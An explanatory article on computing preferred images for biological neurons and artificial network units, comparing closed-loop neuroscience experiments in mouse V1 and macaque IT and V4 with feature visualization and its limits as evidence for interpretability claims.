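# What neuroscience experiments with model-synthesized stimuli teach about validating interpretability claims

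## How a preferred image is computed for a neuron or an artificial unit

Neurons in the visual system fire strongly in response to some images and hardly at all to most others. Artificial neural networks that recognize images contain units that behave similarly, such as the channels of a convolutional network. Many papers call these units "neurons" too. In both neuroscience and interpretability research, researchers try to find out what a neuron or unit detects by computing the image that should activate it most.

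Since 2019, neuroscientists have used deep networks fitted to recordings from animals to compute preferred images for neurons. They have then shown the images to the same animals to see whether the neurons fire as predicted. Researchers in interpretability, which studies how artificial networks arrive at their outputs, compute the same kind of image for artificial units but often don't test it further. People disagree about what the animal experiments establish and about whether claims about artificial units should have to pass a comparable test.

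### Firing rates, areas and hand-picked stimuli

A neuron signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. The rate varies even when the image stays the same, so experimenters show each image several times and average the rates. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, point out that this average only approximates an underlying rate that nobody can observe, though it gets closer with more presentations.

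A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual scene where a stimulus can change the neuron's firing. Its selectivity describes which inputs make it respond strongly and which do not. *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) gives the textbook example of a neuron that fires more when an edge at 45 degrees appears.

That neuron would be in the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex. From there they pass through intermediate areas, including V4, to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). On the usual account, which *Brain2GAN* summarizes, neurons early in this pathway respond to simple local features, such as the orientation of an edge, and later ones respond to complex combinations of features. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, warn that this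 account holds up less well when experimenters show a broad range of photographs. For example, a single neuron might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

The oldest way to find a neuron's preferred stimulus is to guess. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and orientations. Later researchers tried curved shapes, then faces, and found neurons that responded to those too. But guessing can only find stimuli that researchers think to try. Large collections of photographs help only partly. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) observe in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that a photograph that activates a unit is often ambiguous. If it shows a bird on a branch, for example, the unit may be responding to the bird or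 to the branch.

### Encoding models

Computing a preferred image requires a function that gives the response to any image. For an artificial unit, the network itself is that function, but researchers have to build one for a neuron.

An encoding model, also called a digital twin, takes an image and returns a predicted response for each recorded neuron. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* describes the common design, which has two parts. The core is a neural network that turns the image into a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position for how strongly various local patterns appear there. All the neurons share it. Each neuron also has a readout of its own, consisting of a position on the grid (where its receptive field lies) and one weight for each feature. The model multiplies the features at that position by the weights and adds up the products:

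r(x) = g(w · φ(x, p) + b)

Here x is the image, φ(x, p) gives the core's features at position p, w contains the neuron's weights, and b is a constant. The function g is usually a simple one that keeps the predicted rate from going negative. Data from every recorded neuron help fit the shared core, so each readout has only a modest number of parameters left to fit.

To fit the model, the experimenters record responses to a large set of images, often thousands, and adjust the core and the readouts until the predictions come close to the recordings, as in any other supervised learning. They can also start with a core from an existing vision network. The V1 model in *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of monkey visual neurons, uses the first layer of ConvNeXt, which the researchers fine-tuned on their recordings.

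A flexible model can reproduce the responses it was fitted to by fitting their noise, so it has to be scored on held-out images, which were not used in the fitting. The usual score is the correlation, across those images, between the predicted response and the recorded response averaged over repeats. *Letting the neural code speak* analyzes selectivity only in neurons with a correlation above 0.4, which left 438 neurons in V1 (84% of those recorded) but only 205 in V4 (52%).

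### The noise ceiling

A correlation of 0.4 would be poor for some neurons but may be close to the best that any model could do for others. Schoppe and colleagues give the example of a correlation of 0.5, which could come from an excellent model of a noisy neuron or a bad model of a reliable one.

The noise ceiling separates these cases. It is the best score any model could reach, given how much the neuron's response varies when the same image is repeated. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the standard expression for responses averaged over n repeats:

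ceiling = √( S / (S + V/n) )

S is the signal variance, meaning how much the neuron's true average response varies from image to image. V is the noise variance, meaning how much the neuron's responses to repeated presentations of the same image vary around their average.

Suppose the signal variance S is 16 and the single-trial noise variance V is 90, in squared spikes per second, and the experimenter shows each test image ten times. Averaging cuts the noise variance to 9, so the ceiling on the correlation is √(16/25), or 0.8. If the model's predictions correlate at 0.6 with the averaged responses, the normalized correlation is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Squaring this gives the share of the explainable variance that the model captures, about 56%. With forty repeats, the ceiling would rise to 0.94 and the same model's raw correlation to about 0.70, but its normalized correlation would stay at 0.75.

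In practice nobody knows S and V, and the ceiling has to come from the recordings. Schoppe and colleagues derived a direct estimate:

ceiling ≈ √( (nA − B) / ((n − 1)A) )

A is the variance across images of the averaged response, and B is the variance across images calculated separately for each presentation and then averaged. In the example, A would be 25 and B would be 106, and the formula again gives 0.8. Recent papers still use this formula. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* applies it with ten repeats of each held-out image, and *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* normalizes its scores in the same way.

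Mistakes in this calculation tend to overstate how well the model predicts responses. An older method of estimating the ceiling splits the repeats into two halves and correlates their averages. In the example, that correlation would be about 0.47. A standard correction for using only half the data in each average raises it to a reliability of 0.64, and the square root of 0.64 gives the ceiling, 0.8. Maier and colleagues report that researchers often use the reliability itself as the maximum correlation. Here, that would mean dividing 0.6 by 0.64 to get 0.94, which would make a middling model look almost perfect.

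Maier and colleagues also show that the variance-based estimate is too low when the stimulus-driven part of the response changes between repeats, which may happen when the animal's internal state changes. They compared their predictions with brain-imaging and scalp recordings, not single-neuron recordings, so the size of the error for single neurons is still unknown.

### Activation maximization

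Given a function f(x) that returns a response for any image x, one can search for the image at which f is largest. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed this for units in artificial networks and called it activation maximization. With the refinements that later work added, the problem looks like this:

x* = arg max [ f(x) − λR(x) ], with the contrast of x held fixed

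The function f is the activation of an artificial unit, or the response that the encoding model predicts for a neuron. Neuroscientists call the solution x* for a neuron its most exciting image, or MEI. R is a penalty on images that look wrong in some specified way, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Contrast is limited because the problem may otherwise have no solution. If a unit computes a weighted sum of pixel values, f(x) = w · x, doubling the contrast of the image doubles the activation, and this can be repeated indefinitely. If the length of x is fixed at ρ, the best image is ρw/‖w‖, which is the unit's weights drawn as a picture. Erhan and colleagues note that their method gives this result in the first layer of a network. Fixing the contrast also makes later comparisons fair, since a neuron may fire more for a high-contrast image regardless of what it depicts.

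For anything deeper than the first layer there is no such formula and the computer has to search. The standard method is gradient ascent. It starts from an image of random noise. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also serves to train networks, computes for every pixel how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The program then changes all the pixels by a small step in the direction that helps:

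x(t+1) = x(t) + ε₁ ∂f/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x

It resets the contrast and repeats until the activation stops rising. The network's weights stay as they are throughout.

Gradient ascent guarantees only a local peak. A different starting image could lead to a different peak, and it would then be unclear which one to call the preferred image. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts for units in small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units and found that the patterns were mostly specific to the units they came from. Patterns are not always this specific in larger networks. Nguyen and colleagues mention that an image optimized for the output unit "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well, because the two antelopes are hard to tell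 apart.

### Why the search needs a penalty or a generator

When people applied the basic method to larger networks, they mostly got images that looked like static. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a classifier labels "bell pepper", with a high activation for that unit, but in which people see only fine-grained noise.

Feature visualization is activation maximization applied to an artificial unit to show people what it detects. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the article that did much to popularize the method, treats noise in the resulting images as the central difficulty. It attributes part of the noise to layers that skip or pool pixels. The gradient picks up a checkerboard pattern as it passes back through these layers, and the search then writes that pattern into the image. According to the article, nobody fully understands the effect. It is closely related to adversarial examples,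 which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network changes its answer.

One common choice for the penalty R is total variation, which sums the differences between neighboring pixels and so penalizes speckle. Blurring the image slightly after each step has a similar effect, though it also weakens real edges. Researchers also shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up. These methods all act on local texture, so the bell pepper image becomes recognizable but may contain several scattered pieces of pepper and no whole one.

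An image generator constrains the search much more tightly. This is a second network, trained beforehand to turn a short list of numbers, a code, into something resembling a natural image. The search now runs over codes h instead of pixels:

h* = arg max [ f(G(h)) − R(h) ]

In the version that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the code has 4,096 numbers, while their color images have about 155,000 pixel values each. Changing one number in the code alters many pixels coherently, and the results look far more like photographs. However, some of what makes the picture look natural comes from the generator. *Feature Visualization* raises this concern about learned image models in general, noting that with a strong one, it may be unclear which parts of the picture reflect the unit.

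No choice of penalty is neutral. Without a penalty, the image shows what maximizes f, but it is often useless to a human reader. A strong penalty makes the image readable, but the image is then partly an artifact of that penalty.

### Searching without gradients

Backpropagation requires every weight in the network. As Xiao and Kreiman noted in 2019, nobody knows those weights for a brain, so backpropagation can't compute a gradient for a living neuron.

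A preferred image can be found by trial and error, without knowing how the neuron is wired. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) describes a loop that starts with a set of random codes, which a generator turns into images. The experimenter shows the images and gives each one a score, such as the number of spikes it evoked. A genetic algorithm then breeds new codes, favoring those with higher scores, and the loop repeats.

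The method was tested on artificial units without using their weights. One was the "goldfish" output unit of an image classifier. The best of 10,000 randomly chosen photographs activated this unit to 30.67, and the best of more than 1.4 million reached 40.55. After 500 rounds of 20 images each, the search produced an image that reached 72.42. Choosing stimuli only from a set of photographs can therefore miss images that activate a unit much more strongly.

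Wang and Ponce used a closely related method on macaque neurons. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by a 150-millisecond gap, and its score was the mean firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared. They ran two searches at once for each recording site, one using a generator of textures and the other a generator of photographic objects. At one site in IT, the texture search produced a brown curved surface and the object search produced a bird-like creature on grass. The two images evoked about the same firing rate.

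The alternative to trial-and-error search on the neuron is to fit an encoding model first and run gradient ascent on the model. The main advantage is that one can try many more images. At four images a second, 10,000 presentations to an animal take about 42 minutes if it keeps its gaze steady, and a million would take nearly three days without a break. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports screening more than a million images per neuron on digital twins. But gradient ascent optimizes the model's response, so the resulting image may not be the best one for the neuron. Trial-and-error search is slow and its scores are noisy, but every score is a response of the actual neuron.

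### Predicting, driving and explaining

Somebody who publishes a preferred image may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one of them does not automatically support another.

A model predicts a neuron or unit if its outputs match the responses to inputs that were not used to build it. The match is measured by the correlation on these held-out inputs, which for a neuron is divided by the noise ceiling. This score measures accuracy on images like those in the test set, which are typically photographs. Activation maximization searches for images that make the model's output extreme, and these may not resemble anything in the test set.

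An image drives a neuron if the neuron fires more when the animal sees it than when the animal sees reasonable comparison images. The direct check is a closed-loop test, in which experimenters show the synthesized image to the same neuron they used to build the model. In-silico verification, which checks the image only on the encoding model, is weaker. *Dual-feature selectivity* lists its reliance on model predictions as its first limitation. It supports those predictions by noting that earlier experiments confirmed similar ones in living animals, that the analysis covers only well-predicted neurons, and that separate models agree. Those are decent reasons to expect that the images would drive the real neurons. Experimenters can also find a powerful stimulus without any model of the neuron, by using the XDream search.

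For an artificial unit, the claim that an optimized image drives it needs almost no separate test. The optimization maximizes the unit's own activation, so its final value is already the measurement, and showing the unit the image again would add no information. In an animal, researchers optimize the image using an encoding model's prediction of the neuron's response. That model may be wrong, so testing the image on the real neuron is informative.

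Explaining a unit means saying correctly what it does, including which inputs activate it weakly or not at all and what its activity contributes to later processing. Erhan and colleagues were cautious about inferring this from a maximally activating pattern, which they wrote "could be a good first-order representation" of what the unit does. *Feature Visualization* gives an example of this inference going wrong. A single optimized image for one unit showed eyes and downward-curving edges, and a viewer might well have concluded that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. Several more images were then optimized for the same unit with an extra term that pushed them to differ from one another. Some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward. The unit responded mostly to the texture of fur, and a photograph of a spoon was among those that activated it.

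## The case for prediction and control as the test: the 2019 experiments

People can easily misread a preferred image, so some neuroscientists would rather judge a model of a neuron by whether it correctly predicts the neuron's responses to images the animal has not seen before. In 2019, three groups published experiments along these lines in mouse V1, macaque IT and macaque V4.

Critics had questioned whether deep networks provide any understanding of the visual system. James DiCarlo, whose laboratory at MIT ran the V4 experiment, says in MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* that he would rather demonstrate an application than debate this, because "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful". His colleague Kohitij Kar says in the same article that experimenters and modelers tend to work separately, so they rarely put models to a real test. Pouya Bashivan,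 who led the experiment with Kar, says that earlier work only predicted neurons' responses to new images, while theirs used the model to drive neurons into chosen states.

This test is hard because deep networks often do badly on inputs unlike the ones they trained on. Walker, Sinz and colleagues, who ran the mouse experiment, say in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019) that for this reason nobody could know beforehand whether their synthesized images would work. If a model badly overestimates the response to some odd texture, gradient ascent may well end at that texture, and the neuron will barely respond when the animal sees it.

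The synthesized images are also unlikely to have succeeded by luck. In the mouse experiment, the models predicted that only 0.04% of natural image patches would activate a neuron more than three quarters as strongly as its MEI.

Some people accept the test but don't think it is enough. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023), a commentary on deep networks as models of human vision, argues that nobody should trust an explanation that fails to predict, but that prediction alone adds nothing to our understanding.

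### The loop in mouse V1

Walker and Sinz's procedure, which they call an inception loop, takes at least two days. On the first day, a mouse on a treadmill looked at 5,000 different grayscale photographs for half a second each. It also saw 100 other photographs ten times each, which the researchers kept for testing the model. A microscope recorded the glow of a protein that brightens when a neuron is active, in more than 2,000 neurons per mouse. The recorded responses are therefore estimates of activity from fluorescence, not spike counts.

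The researchers trained a network overnight on the 5,000 photographs, using 4,477 to fit the weights and 523 to choose settings and decide when to stop. The network had the usual shared core and individual readouts, plus two parts that account for the mouse's behavior. Training a mouse to hold its gaze is impractical, so one part shifts the receptive fields according to where the pupil points. The other scales the predicted responses according to how fast the mouse is running and how wide its pupils are.

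On the 100 test photographs, the network reached 77.8% of the "oracle" score, an estimate of the best achievable score. The researchers computed the oracle score by correlating each response to a repeated photograph with the mean of the other nine responses to it. This somewhat underestimates the best achievable score, because a mean of nine responses is still noisy. The earlier example neuron, with a signal variance of 16 and a noise variance of 90, would have an oracle score of about 0.30, but a perfect model's predictions would correlate at 0.39 with its single responses. A model at 77.8% of the oracle score would therefore reach only about 61% of the true maximum for that neuron. The difference is smaller for more reliable neurons.

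The researchers then picked 150 neurons in each of five mice, favoring those that responded reliably and that the models predicted well, and computed an MEI for each. They trained four copies of the network from different random starts and averaged their gradients, which reduces the fine-grained noise that any single copy would add. Many of the resulting images contain sharp corners, checkerboards, dotted textures and curved strokes, quite unlike the simple edges and stripes that people associate with V1.

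On later days, the researchers showed the same mice each MEI 20 times. To find the same neurons again, they located each one by its position in a three-dimensional scan of the tissue, then checked the matches by comparing responses to repeated photographs across days. They also gave the MEIs equal average brightness and contrast.

Each mouse saw all 150 of its MEIs, so the model of each neuron had to predict 150 responses, 149 of them to images made for other neurons. Across the 750 neurons, the predicted and recorded responses correlated at 0.68 on average. This tests more than whether a neuron's own MEI excites it, since wrongly predicting strong responses to the other images would lower the correlation. But most neurons stayed near their baseline for most MEIs, so a few strong responses may account for much of the correlation.

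### What the rival images rule out

A strong response to an MEI is weak evidence by itself, because a neuron may respond to almost anything vivid in the right place. Walker and Sinz therefore compared the MEIs with the images that simpler accounts of the same neurons predict would excite them most.

| Rival image | Neurons tested | MEI evoked more | MEI significantly better | Rival significantly better |
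|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 (five mice) | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 (one mouse) | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best natural patch | 150 (same mouse) | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Full photograph around that patch | 150 (same mouse) | 102 | 62 | 11 |

A difference between a neuron's responses to the two images counts as significant here if a test on its repeated responses gives p < 0.05. If every neuron responded equally to both images, chance would produce about 19 significant results in each direction among 750 neurons, and about 4 in each direction among 150.

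The linear receptive field is the best image for a model that computes a weighted sum of the pixels and passes it through a fixed curve. The researchers built this model by removing the nonlinear steps from the core of their network and fitting it to the same recordings. If the neurons worked this way, the two models should produce the same image, and neither image should evoke more activity than the other. But the MEI evoked more activity in about three quarters of the neurons. The ten reversals are fewer than chance would produce, so there is no sign of a group of neurons that respond best to the linear image. For most individual neurons, though, the difference was too small or too noisy to be significant.

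When the researchers used both images as filters to predict the neuron's responses to the 100 test photographs, the MEI did worse. This is evidence against the objection that the MEI is just a better estimate of the neuron's linear filter. It also shows that an image can excite a neuron more strongly and still be a worse template for predicting its responses to ordinary photographs.

A Gabor pattern is a patch of parallel stripes that fades out toward its edges, and it is the textbook example of what excites a V1 neuron. It is also the best stimulus under the energy model, a standard nonlinear account of V1, so a stimulus that excites a neuron more than the best Gabor counts against both that model and the linear one. The researchers searched a grid of positions, sizes, orientations, stripe widths and phases for the Gabor with the highest predicted response. In the clearest of the four results,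 the MEI drove a significantly stronger response than this Gabor in 93 of 150 neurons and a significantly weaker one in two.

For the natural patches, the researchers took 5,000 previously unused photographs, cropped each one to the size and location of the neuron's MEI, matched the brightness and contrast, and kept the patch with the highest predicted response. An MEI that beats this patch can't owe its success to its size, position or contrast, and the neuron responds more to it than to the best available piece of a real scene. The results were closer in this comparison. The MEI won significantly in 52 neurons, but the patch won in 11, more than chance would produce, so the photograph probably does work better for a few neurons. The winning patches often closely resembled the MEIs, which suggests that such patterns are common in natural scenes.

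Cutting out a patch might also remove something around it that the neuron needs to respond strongly. The full photograph keeps those surroundings, and the MEI still excited 102 of 150 neurons more than the photograph did.

These controls have two weaknesses. The researchers used their own network to choose the Gabors and photographs, so if the network underestimates a neuron's response to some of them, the image that excites the neuron most may never have been tested. Also, all the results for Gabors and photographs come from a single mouse.

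### Evolving images in macaque IT

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) ran the XDream search directly on neurons in monkeys' IT cortex, without an encoding model.

Each search began with 40 grayscale textures. Every later generation combined the previous generation's ten best image codes with 30 newly bred ones. A search ran for up to 250 generations and took one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey would keep its gaze on the spot. Each generation also included 40 ordinary reference images, such as faces, body parts, places and line drawings. A neuron's firing can drift over a long session, but if responses to the evolved images rise while responses to the reference images don't, drift can't be the reason.

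The researchers ran 46 of these experiments in six monkeys. Responses to the evolved images changed significantly in 45 of the experiments, and the average increase ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the monkey. The average change for reference images ranged from a decrease of 11 to an increase of 9 spikes per second.

The comparison with the best natural images is less one-sided. The strongest response to an evolved image was significantly higher than the strongest response to a reference image in 24 of the 46 experiments and significantly lower in one. The other 21 showed no significant difference. According to the paper's highlights, evolved images activated neurons more than large numbers of natural images, which is true of about half the experiments. The sets of natural images were also fairly small, with 108 or 2,550 pictures in the paper's illustrated examples.

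At one recording site, photographs of the monkeys' caretaker in a protective mask and gown evoked four more spikes per second than the evolved images did. Even there, the search, which had started from random textures, produced an image that looked a bit like this person.

During a search, each image's score comes from single noisy responses, so some images may survive partly by luck. Showing the images again addresses this problem, and Ponce and colleagues did so for one neuron two days later. They showed the best image from each generation and 2,550 natural images, 10 to 12 times each. Images from later generations still evoked stronger responses than those from earlier ones. They also repeated the whole search for this neuron on other days, and each time it produced a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Among the natural images, the neuron responded most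 to monkeys' faces and torsos.

They also compared their method directly with the model-based one at two sites in one monkey. They fitted an encoding model to responses to natural images, then used it to optimize new images. The evolved images evoked significantly stronger responses than the model-optimized ones. The model was fairly simple, built on one layer of an older network, so this result doesn't show that trial and error beats every model.

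### Predicting responses to new photographs

Using a neuron's responses to evolve an image involves no prediction, so Ponce and colleagues added a test that does. If the evolved image captures what the neuron responds to, photographs that resemble it should evoke stronger responses than photographs that don't.

To measure resemblance, they ran the evolved image and two large collections of photographs, one of about 60,000 and the other of about 100,000, through the image classifier AlexNet and compared the activations in one of its later layers. From these they picked the ten photographs nearest to the evolved image, ten from the middle of the range and the ten farthest away. They then recorded the same neuron's responses to all 30 photographs and the last generation of evolved images in the same session.

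They did this after three or four searches in each of three monkeys. The evolved images evoked the strongest responses, followed by the nearest photographs, then the middle and far ones. With each step from near to middle to far, the response fell by a median of 5.7 to 21.1 spikes per second, depending on the monkey.

This result supports a broader claim than a high score for a single synthetic picture, because it concerns ordinary photographs, including ones that should evoke only a fairly weak response from the neuron. But the test is coarse, with only three levels, and a description as vague as "animals and not buildings" might have been enough to order many of the photographs correctly. The researchers say their result doesn't mean that AlexNet's measure of similarity is the best model of IT neurons.

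Another of their experiments suggests caution about generalizing from evolved images. IT neurons often keep their preferences when an object moves, grows or rotates, which neuroscientists call invariance. The researchers showed three evolved images and three natural ones, each at three positions, three sizes and four rotations. They measured invariance by whether the images kept the same order, from most to least effective, after each change. The order was more stable for the natural images. Ponce and colleagues conclude that invariance may depend on how effective the test images are, and so may not be a fixed property of a neuron.

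Part of this difference may come from how the images were chosen. The natural images came from the near, middle and far groups, so the responses to them should have been well spread out. All three evolved images came from the final generation and were probably about equally effective, so noise could easily have changed their ranking.

### Checks where the right answer is available

Nobody knows the true best image for an IT neuron, so we can't tell how close the search came to it. Ponce and colleagues therefore also ran the search in cases where they could determine the best image by other means.

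They began with units in CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. The weights of a first-layer unit directly give the image that activates it most, and the evolved images resembled those images. They then tested 100 units in each of four layers, and most of the evolved images activated their units more strongly than any of 1.4 million photographs did. Some of these simulated runs also exposed a flaw in the generator, which sometimes drew a patch of the same shape right of center, regardless of the target unit. The same patch appears in some of the images evolved from monkey neurons, and without these runs, people might have mistaken it for something the neurons detect.

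The other check used a seventh monkey and four recording sites in V1. The researchers measured each site's preferred orientation with striped gratings and compared it with the orientations in the part of the evolved image that fell inside the receptive field. The two correlated at 0.59 on average, against 0.01 for shuffled data, and the match was significant in five of six experiments. So the search can recover a preference that neuroscientists had already established with other methods.

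Xiao and Kreiman extended the checks on artificial units to five more networks trained on the same photographs and one trained mainly on scenes. The evolved images beat the best of 10,000 random photographs in every layer tested except the early layers of two networks. They also made the units noisy, like neurons, by drawing each response from a random process. The search did worse with this noise, but even when a good image evoked only about five spikes, in every layer tested except the deepest it found images better than any of the 1.4 million photographs for around half the units.

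The checks also showed limits of the search. Ten different random starts led to similar activations but different images. When Xiao and Kreiman blended two such images, the blend activated units in the deeper layers less than either original did, which suggests that a unit's response can have several separate peaks. Starting the search from the 20 photographs that a unit responded to most led to higher final activations in the deeper layers. In their earlier preprint, Xiao and Kreiman infer from this that 10,000 presentations may not be enough to reach the best possible image. An image found by such a search is thus a strong stimulus, but there may well be stronger ones that look different.

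### Controlling several neurons in macaque V4

In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) aimed to do more than find a strong stimulus for one V4 neuron. They used a network trained to name the objects in more than a million photographs. They showed the same images to the animals and to the network, and used the responses to map between 5 and 40 V4 neurons at a time onto the network. They could then specify the activity they wanted and compute an image that should produce it.

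They called their first goal stretching, which means pushing a neuron's activity beyond its natural range. The images they computed contained patches of repeating texture and didn't look like objects. According to Simons Foundation's *Recurrent Connections Improve Neural Network Models of Vision* (2019), these images made neurons fire 39% above the highest rate that regular images produced. MIT News describes the result more loosely as about 40% more activity than with natural images, which could mean more than with the average natural image, a much weaker result. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, supports the stronger reading because it describes activity "beyond naturally occurring levels".

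The second goal was to activate one neuron strongly while keeping its neighbors quiet. This is a harder test because a generally vivid image excites many neurons at once. To activate only one, the model must also correctly predict what the others don't respond to. The abstract reports independent control even of sites whose receptive fields overlap. Without overlap, the task would be fairly easy, because one could put a pattern in one neuron's receptive field and leave the rest of the image blank. MIT News reports that the method worked for most of the neurons tested, with little increase in the activity of surrounding neurons.

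The same experiment shows that a model can control neurons without accurately predicting their responses. The model was nearly 90% accurate in predicting responses to natural images but only about 54% accurate for the synthesized ones. It could still drive neurons past their usual maximum, presumably because that only requires identifying images that evoke unusually strong responses, not predicting the size of each response accurately. Aaron Batista, a bioengineer who wasn't involved, called the work "perhaps the strongest validation so far" of using artificial networks to understand real ones, but the lower accuracy on synthesized images is a reason to be more cautious about how much understanding the model provides.

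DiCarlo's group later tried something similar in IT, in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025). They made small changes to ordinary photographs instead of synthesizing whole images. They recorded responses to natural images one day, fitted the model overnight, and showed both the original and the altered photographs the next day. They aimed to raise the activity of chosen sites while keeping the others at the level that the original photograph evoked.

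They scored both halves of this aim. Let r(x) be the list of responses from n sites to a photograph x, and let δ be the change to its pixels. The effect of the change is

Δ = r(x + δ) − r(x)

If u is the intended direction (for a single target site, a 1 for that site and 0 for all the others), then

on-target effect = Δ · u

off-target effect = ‖Δ − (Δ · u)u‖ / √(n − 1)

Dividing by √(n − 1) converts the total off-target effect into a typical effect per remaining direction, so the two scores are comparable. The researchers also rescaled the responses to each site's normal range and removed the correlations between sites. Suppose there are ten sites, the target rises by 2.6 units and the other nine each change by 1. The typical off-target effect is then √9/√9, or 1, and the ratio is 2.6.

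That is the average ratio they measured across several experiments in three monkeys. When they averaged the effects over many photographs before computing the ratio, it rose to 4.9, because the side effects differed between photographs and partly canceled out. At one site, where natural images had evoked between 54 and 294 spikes per second, the altered photographs evoked 514 on average. At another site, the altered photographs evoked 152 on average, a large increase but still below that site's natural maximum of 164. Each site picks up several nearby neurons, so these results do not show control of single cells.

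The model was good at ranking which combinations of sites would be easy to raise, but it overestimated how large the effects would be and how well it could confine them to the target sites. Gaziv and colleagues explored one possible reason in a simulation. They replaced the monkey with units from the model and fitted the model to these units as if they were neurons. Even with a huge number of images to fit, the ratio of on-target to off-target effects was five times lower than predicted. Small fitting errors can therefore spoil precise control even when the underlying network is exactly right.

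The altered photographs look almost identical to the originals. A person comparing them would struggle to say what had changed, let alone why the change should excite one site and not its neighbors. This kind of control can therefore succeed without anyone being able to describe what the neurons detect, which fits DiCarlo's view that a model can be useful whether or not anyone understands it.

### Standards the experiments share

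All three 2019 experiments compare the synthesized image with strong alternatives, which makes its success more informative. Beating random photographs would show only that the search had some effect. Beating the best Gabor is evidence against a specific and popular theory of V1, and beating the best of several thousand photographs suggests that choosing stimuli by hand would have missed something. The mouse experiment has the best controls of this kind, because each one represents a different explanation of why the MEI might work.

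The experiments also test the images on the same cells they were made for, which matters because neighboring neurons may respond to quite different things. Walker and Sinz had to find their neurons again under the microscope. Ponce and colleagues used electrodes that stayed in place in most of their monkeys. They compared searches at the same site on different days and confirmed that the site's preferences among image categories had hardly changed, with correlations above 0.89.

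Finally, the researchers committed to predictions before they saw the responses. In mouse V1 and macaque V4, they computed the images from earlier recordings and then tested them. The IT searches alone don't meet this standard, because the neuron's responses guided the image throughout, but the test with near, middle and far photographs does. Without such a commitment, researchers can too easily find a story that connects an image to a response they have already seen. Committing to predictions doesn't replace blinding, and Walker and Sinz state that they didn't collect or analyze their data blind.

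An artificial unit meets the same-cell standard automatically, so the other two standards would matter most. Someone who concludes from a preferred image that a unit detects fur could choose near, middle and far photographs in advance, add others that fit rival descriptions, such as whiskers or brown carpets, and check whether the activations come out in the predicted order.

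## The case that a strongly driving image does not explain ordinary behaviour

A preferred image shows what a neuron or unit does at the top of its range, where ordinary images almost never drive it. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers ran more than 41 million crops of natural images through an encoding model of mouse V1. Only 0.006% of the crops brought a neuron to 85% of its response to its MEI. So even if an MEI passes every test in the 2019 experiments, we may still not know how the neuron responds to nearly all of what the mouse sees.

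Critics of feature visualization make the same complaint about artificial units. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) mentions the worry that an image made to maximize a unit's activation may leave out features that activate it to, say, 70% of its maximum. If those features are common, they may explain more of the unit's ordinary behaviour than the features in the image do.

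### What a maximum reveals about a function

Imagine two units whose activation depends only on how closely the input resembles some pattern, on a scale x from 0 to 1. One has activation x¹⁰ and the other x^(1/10). Both rise from 0 at x = 0 to a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so the same image drives both most strongly. But at x = 0.5, the x¹⁰ unit is at about 0.001 and the x^(1/10) unit at about 0.93. The x¹⁰ unit is nearly inactive unless the input closely matches the pattern, while the other is active for almost anything that faintly resembles it.

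Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove a general version of this. Let f be a function that takes an image and returns an activation. Somebody learns the image at which f is highest, the image at which it is lowest, and both activations, which is more than most visualizations provide. They may then use any rule D they like to predict f for all other images. One rule is always available, which is to guess the midpoint every time. Its error can never exceed half the range:

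|f(x) − D(x)| ≤ (f_max − f_min) / 2 for every image x

The theorem is that no rule can guarantee an error smaller than half the range. For any rule and any f, there is another function of the same type with the same best and worst images and the same activations on them, for which the rule is off by at least half the range on some image. A second theorem is that no rule can guarantee a correct answer even to the easier question of whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

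"The same type" matters here, because one might hope to escape by knowing something about f. It doesn't help to know that f is a neural network, or even a network that somebody trained in the usual way by reducing its errors on data. Nor does it help to know that f always rises as its inputs rise. Even a weighted sum causes trouble once it has two inputs. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and so does a. Whatever a is, the maximum is at (1, 1) and the minimum at (0, 0). For the input (1, 0), though, the activation is a, which could be 0.01 or 0.99. A preferred image that contains both eyes and fur is ambiguous in the same way, since it doesn't show how much each of them contributes.

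The exceptions are narrow. If f is a straight line in a single variable, its values at the two ends determine every value in between. A limit on how fast f changes would also help. If f changes by at most L per unit of distance between images, an image at distance δ from the best one has an activation of at least f_max − Lδ. This bound is useful only when L is small, and adversarial examples suggest that L is usually large for image classifiers.

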